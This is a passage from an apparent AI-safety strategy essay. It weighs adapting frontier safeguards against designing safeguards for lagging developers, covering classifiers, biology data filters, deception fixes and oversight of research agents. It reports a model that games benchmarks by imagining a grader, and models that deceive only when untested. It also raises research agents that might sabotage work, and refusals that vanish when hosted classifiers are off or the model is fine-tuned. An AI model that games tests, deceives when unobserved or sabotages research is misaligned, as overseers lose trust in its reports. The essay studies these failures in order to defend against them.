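| 3 months | 57% | 74% | 80% |
| 12 months | 20% | 32% | 44% |

Nobody has measured these rates, so the percentages aren't forecasts. But fast defenders with a 3-month lag do better than slow ones with a 12-month lag, which suggests that helping hospitals and software maintainers act faster could help more than delaying followers. Toner thinks frontier models can provide some defense against weaker ones, but only as part of a broader effort.

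### Arguments for designing for followers early

Frontier developers may not share what they find. METR took almost 4 months to report publicly that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold for automated research. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that governments should publish alignment methods even if they keep capabilities secret, because this makes everyone safer and gives rivals little advantage. Some methods improve both alignment and capabilities. For these, the essay proposes removing the details that matter for capabilities, even though this makes the method harder to reproduce. That compromise serves followers poorly because they need those details most.

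Still, frontier developers have published a good deal about their safety methods, including the design of Anthropic's classifiers and a complete auditing tool. Secrecy probably keeps followers from learning about failures more than it keeps them from learning about methods.

A follower's model may also fail in ways that frontier models don't. LatchBio, a company that tests models on biology tasks, read records of Kimi K3's work and found that the model kept referring to a "grader", even when there wasn't one. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the company hadn't noticed this in any other model, although Kimi K3 performed only about as well as the older Claude Opus 4.6 on most of its tests. Frontier developers may have seen the same habit in unreleased models and trained it away, but they hadn't published a fix that a follower could copy.

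Some choices, such as data filters, also have to come before training, though this applies to only a few methods.

The last argument is that one careless release may be enough to cause harm. If seven open-weight developers each have a 90% chance of adopting a safeguard, and they decide independently, the chance that all seven adopt it is about 48%. This weakens the case for both strategies, since a method designed for followers also fails if one important follower ignores it.

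A developer can argue that its own release adds little risk if an equally dangerous model is already available. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3. The Kimi K3 group scored 6.6 on average and the Beam group 0.4, but the difference wasn't statistically significant and one outlier had a large effect. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but a comparison between two models can't establish that by itself, because both might help more than having no AI. Comparing a release with existing models is reasonable for a single developer, but it makes the first careless release especially important, because every later developer can use it to justify their own.

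### A three-step procedure

Before starting, write down the danger, the kind of follower, and the last moment at which the follower could add the method.

1. Check whether the method needs anything the follower will never have. If it does, ignore the lag and look for a method that works without it. If there isn't one, spend the money on defences outside the model, or argue against releasing the model.
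2. If the follower can get everything it needs, compare the times. Let P be how long before the follower's model crosses the hazard threshold the method has to be ready. Then

   months to spare = L + H − T − P,

   where L is the lag, H the head start and T the transfer time. Try the shortest and longest plausible values. If the answer is always positive, adapt the frontier method. If it is always negative, start on a method for the follower now, or find a stopgap if the follower can add the method late. If it could be either, start both and drop the weaker one when the dates become clearer.
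3. Check whether the follower would use the method if it were free. If so, subtract the likely delay in adoption. If not, work on the follower's reasons for refusing, through law, customers' contracts or a version that makes no work for its staff.

The table applies the second step to four cases. Its inputs are rough, and it leaves out adoption delays.

| Method and follower | H | T | P | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
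|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap classifiers, closed fast follower | 3.5 | 14 | 0 | 7.5 late | 4.5 late | 1.5 early |
| Biology data filter, open-weight developer | 0 | 5 | 4 to 6 | 6 to 8 late | 3 to 5 late | 1 to 3 early |
| Fix for easily measured deception | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 late | 1 early | 7 early |
| Fix for deception that is hard to measure | 0 | 12 to 18 | 0 | 9 to 15 late | 6 to 12 late | 0 to 6 late |
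| Oversight of automated research, published at once | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 late | On time | 6 early |
| The same, published 4 months later | −4 | 5 | 1 | 7 late | 4 late | 2 early |

### Answer-blocking classifiers at a closed fast follower

A closed fast follower runs its own servers, so it can get everything needed to run the classifiers. Anthropic announced them three and a half months before it judged that Claude Opus 4 needed them, and published the low-compute design 11 months after the announcement. The table adds 3 months for the follower to build a copy, but that figure is a guess.

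With a 3-month lag, the cheap version is 7.5 months late, but the follower can use the expensive version until then. If the expensive version also takes 3 months to build, it is ready in time at all three lags. For a company that spends $1 million a month on running its model, the expensive version's 23.7% overhead comes to $237,000 a month. Using it until the cheap version is ready would cost about $1.8 million with a 3-month lag, $1.1 million with 6 months and nothing with 12. In this case, adapting the frontier method is the right choice at all three lags, though a shorter lag makes it more expensive.

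Those figures describe the first generation of classifiers. A follower that reaches the same threshold now can copy the cheap design immediately, so whether it adopts the design matters more than whether the design transfers. Developers may worry that a filter will annoy customers who ask harmless questions. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, which tested 52 models on 542 dangerous and harmless biology prompts written by specialists, gives some evidence against this. During the study, Google added refusals in its interface. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of the dangerous prompts rose by almost 30%, while it answered the harmless ones as often as before.

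A high refusal rate on ordinary requests doesn't show how a model will handle people who try to get around its refusals, so a follower shouldn't conclude from that rate alone that its model refuses enough. Meta, for example, claimed that its Muse Spark model refused 98% of bioweapons requests, according to *Model Capability Assessment and Safeguards for Biological Weaponization* (2026).

### Biological misuse of an open-weight model

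The first step rules out Anthropic's method for this case because nobody can make someone who runs a downloaded model use a classifier. The best-tested alternative is filtering the training data. The table assumes that a frontier developer demonstrates a filter on the day its own model becomes dangerous, that developing a version for followers takes 5 months, and that training takes another 4. The higher value of P allows 2 months for capability gains after release.

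Only the 12-month lag would give open-weight developers time to wait for a frontier filter, and most recent estimates are shorter. Even then, they would have just 1 to 3 months to spare, which a small delay in adoption would use up. They should therefore work on filters now, starting with the small-model tests that cost less than $60,000.

The time may already have run out for one threshold, since even a 12-month lag from Anthropic's decision to strengthen Claude Opus 4's safeguards would have ended in May 2026. A week after that decision, Adler (2025) warned in *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* that other developers would soon build similar models. Adler, who had led dangerous-capability testing at OpenAI, used the term "the adoption problem" for the challenge of getting every developer to follow safe practices. This problem remains unsolved, since the best open-weight model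 in SecureBio's study refused fewer than half of the dangerous prompts.

Anthropic's decision was a precaution, so the open models that have caught up with Opus 4 may still not help a novice much. Adler accepts that getting laboratory materials could be harder than getting the knowledge. But if those models are dangerous, no new filter can protect the copies already in circulation.

Money for that threshold should go mainly to defences outside the model. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argues that restricting a capability becomes less feasible as more developers acquire it, so society also has to adapt. Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing broad-spectrum antivirals and stockpiling protective equipment, all of which work whichever model an attacker used.

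Alexander would wait for a small incident before campaigning to restrict open weights, because governments resist preparing for disasters but react strongly after one. Alexander expects AI to make bioterrorists twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small incident should come first as a warning. But Alexander admits that there may be no attempt between those two points, because attacks are rare and AI is progressing quickly. Going from 2 times to 1,000 times takes about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubled every month and there was one attempt a year on average, the chance of no attempt during those nine months would be 47%. If it doubled every four months, the chance would be 5%.

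A ban after the first attack also couldn't recall weights that people had already downloaded. A political campaign with limited support may have good reason to wait, but that reason doesn't justify postponing a data filter.

When a model is near the next threshold, its developer can measure how dangerous an attacker could make it. In OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before its release. For biology, they used tasks related to creating threats and let the model browse the web. The resulting model was still less capable than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its threshold for high biological risk. A follower can run a test like this while it can still keep the weights private.

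### Deceptive behaviour in a follower's model

Whether a follower model needs its own methods against deception depends more on the kind of deception than on missing assets, since its developer can train it further, audit it and monitor its work. Benchmarks already measure some simple kinds, and a fix for these could realistically transfer in 5 months if a frontier developer releases working code. The fix would then arrive a month before the follower needs it if the lag is 6 months, but 2 months too late if the lag is 3 months.

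A closed follower can probably accept being 2 months late if it limits what the model does in the meantime. An open-weight developer could publish an update later, but not everyone who runs the model would install it, so delaying the release briefly is safer.

A model is much harder to deal with if it deceives people only during long unsupervised tasks, or only when it can tell that nobody is testing it. If a safety method takes 12 to 18 months to transfer, it could arrive 6 months late even if followers trail the frontier by 12 months. Designing a method for followers might not be quicker, since their models may be too weak to show the problem. It makes more sense to continue the research at the frontier and limit what followers' agents can do alone. For example, a software firm could let an agent write code but require a person to approve anything that changes a live system.

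All the deception estimates assume a head start of zero. A method that worked 3 months before the frontier crossed the threshold would be 3 months earlier in every column. For a follower with a 3-month lag, that would be early enough in the easily measured case but not in the harder one.

Followers have to audit their own models, whatever the lag. A frontier developer's tests mostly cover failures its own researchers have seen or imagined, so they might not cover a model that imagines a grader.

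### A follower that automates its own research

Companies can use a model for their own research before they release it, so the method has to be ready earlier than in the previous case. The table allows one month. One danger is that research agents could cut corners or sabotage the work. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) also quotes Google DeepMind's concern that faster AI progress could lead to the "unsafe attainment or proliferation" of other powerful models. Automation could also shorten the lag. A follower that doubled its pace while the frontier continued at its old pace would close a 6-month lag in 6 months.

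*China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese developers were trying to catch up with American companies on self-improving AI. *一天造300万个沙盒，10万张卡自己写系统*, an October article in the Chinese technology outlet Leiphone, found that no Chinese company dared to let AI alter a model's weights directly, but that all of them were changing the systems that build models. Requiring a person to approve changes to the weights is therefore a natural but incomplete safeguard, because an agent that changes the training code or data can affect the next model's weights without touching the current ones.

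A follower has the main assets it needs here. It controls its own research computers, and it can have a weaker, trusted model review the agents' work. The timing depends heavily on when the frontier developer discloses its methods. If it publishes working code on the day its model crosses the threshold, a follower 6 months behind has the code just in time. If it publishes 4 months later, that follower is 4 months late. Tests of coding and research tasks suggest that followers are further behind here than in general, so 6 months is a better estimate of the lag than 3.

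Adoption is the weakest point, because customers never see how a company supervises its research agents and every approval slows its researchers down. A follower's version should therefore add almost no work. The company could record everything its agents do, have a cheap model review the records overnight, and require human approval only for changes to the weights, training code and data. The review wouldn't stop an agent from sabotaging an experiment, but it could reveal the sabotage before the company trained its next model on the results.

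If followers trail the frontier by 3 or 6 months, someone should develop this simple version now. If they trail by 12 months, there is time to adapt a stricter frontier method, but the simple version would still be useful for companies that wouldn't tolerate the stricter one.

### When the length of the lag makes no difference

Even if open-weight models were three years behind the frontier, people who downloaded the weights could still run them without the classifiers, and the developer of the best open model would still have no stronger open model to help. Someone modifying an existing model also couldn't filter its original training data, so money for filtering should go to the companies that train base models.

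A complete product can hide a model's dependence on hosted safeguards. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of several versions of OpenAI's model, including requests for help with evading screening. The model refused every request when the separate biological classifiers were on, but an early version rarely refused when they were off. SecureBio told OpenAI, which about a week later supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

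OpenAI's users had protection either way, because OpenAI hosts the model. If a follower had copied the early version's training and published the weights, downloaders would have received a model with almost no protection against these requests. Anyone considering a frontier method for open-weight use should test it with every hosted safeguard switched off. The updated version would pass that test, but an open-weight developer would also have to check how much fine-tuning removes the refusals.

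### Dividing a research budget

A funder can reduce the risk of choosing the wrong strategy by starting to test every promising frontier method on an open model within weeks of the method's first success. A small team would get a fixed budget and only the data, helper models and computing power that a typical follower has. The team would then measure how much of the original protection remained.

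Suppose each trial costs $50,000 and fully adapting a method costs $500,000. If 3 out of 10 methods depend on something followers can't get, trying all 10 costs $500,000 and saves $1.5 million of wasted work. The trials would break even if they ruled out just one method in ten. They would also let people start on a substitute perhaps a year sooner, which is worth far more than the money when the lag is 4 to 6 months.

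Trials on small models can mislead in both directions. An early safety prompt hurt only smaller models, so a trial on one of them would have led a funder to reject it too soon. A method can also look good because the small model is too weak to show the failure. If a result would change where a lot of money goes, the team should repeat the trial on the strongest open model it can afford.

The trials depend on frontier developers sharing methods before publishing them. A frontier developer that also releases open-weight models, as OpenAI does, could run the trials itself and avoid showing unfinished work to competitors.

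Frontier developers already have a reason to pay for methods that protect their own models, so money from governments and charities probably does more good when spent on work those companies neglect, such as safeguards that survive fine-tuning. That work can also help frontier developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that closed developers frequently adopt techniques and safety practices developed for open-weight models.

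For an outside funder with $10 million, a reasonable starting point would be:

| Use of the money | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early trials on open models | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Methods designed for followers | $5 million | $4 million | $2 million |
| Adapting frontier methods | $2 million | $3 million | $5 million |
| Getting followers to adopt methods | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |

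The exact amounts are a judgement. A funder that cares mainly about alignment should put more into adapting frontier methods than one that cares mainly about misuse. Defences outside the model, such as vaccines and DNA screening, need separate and much larger budgets. The $2 million for follower-specific methods at a 12-month lag would go to problems that more time can't solve, especially how to safeguard weights that anyone can modify.
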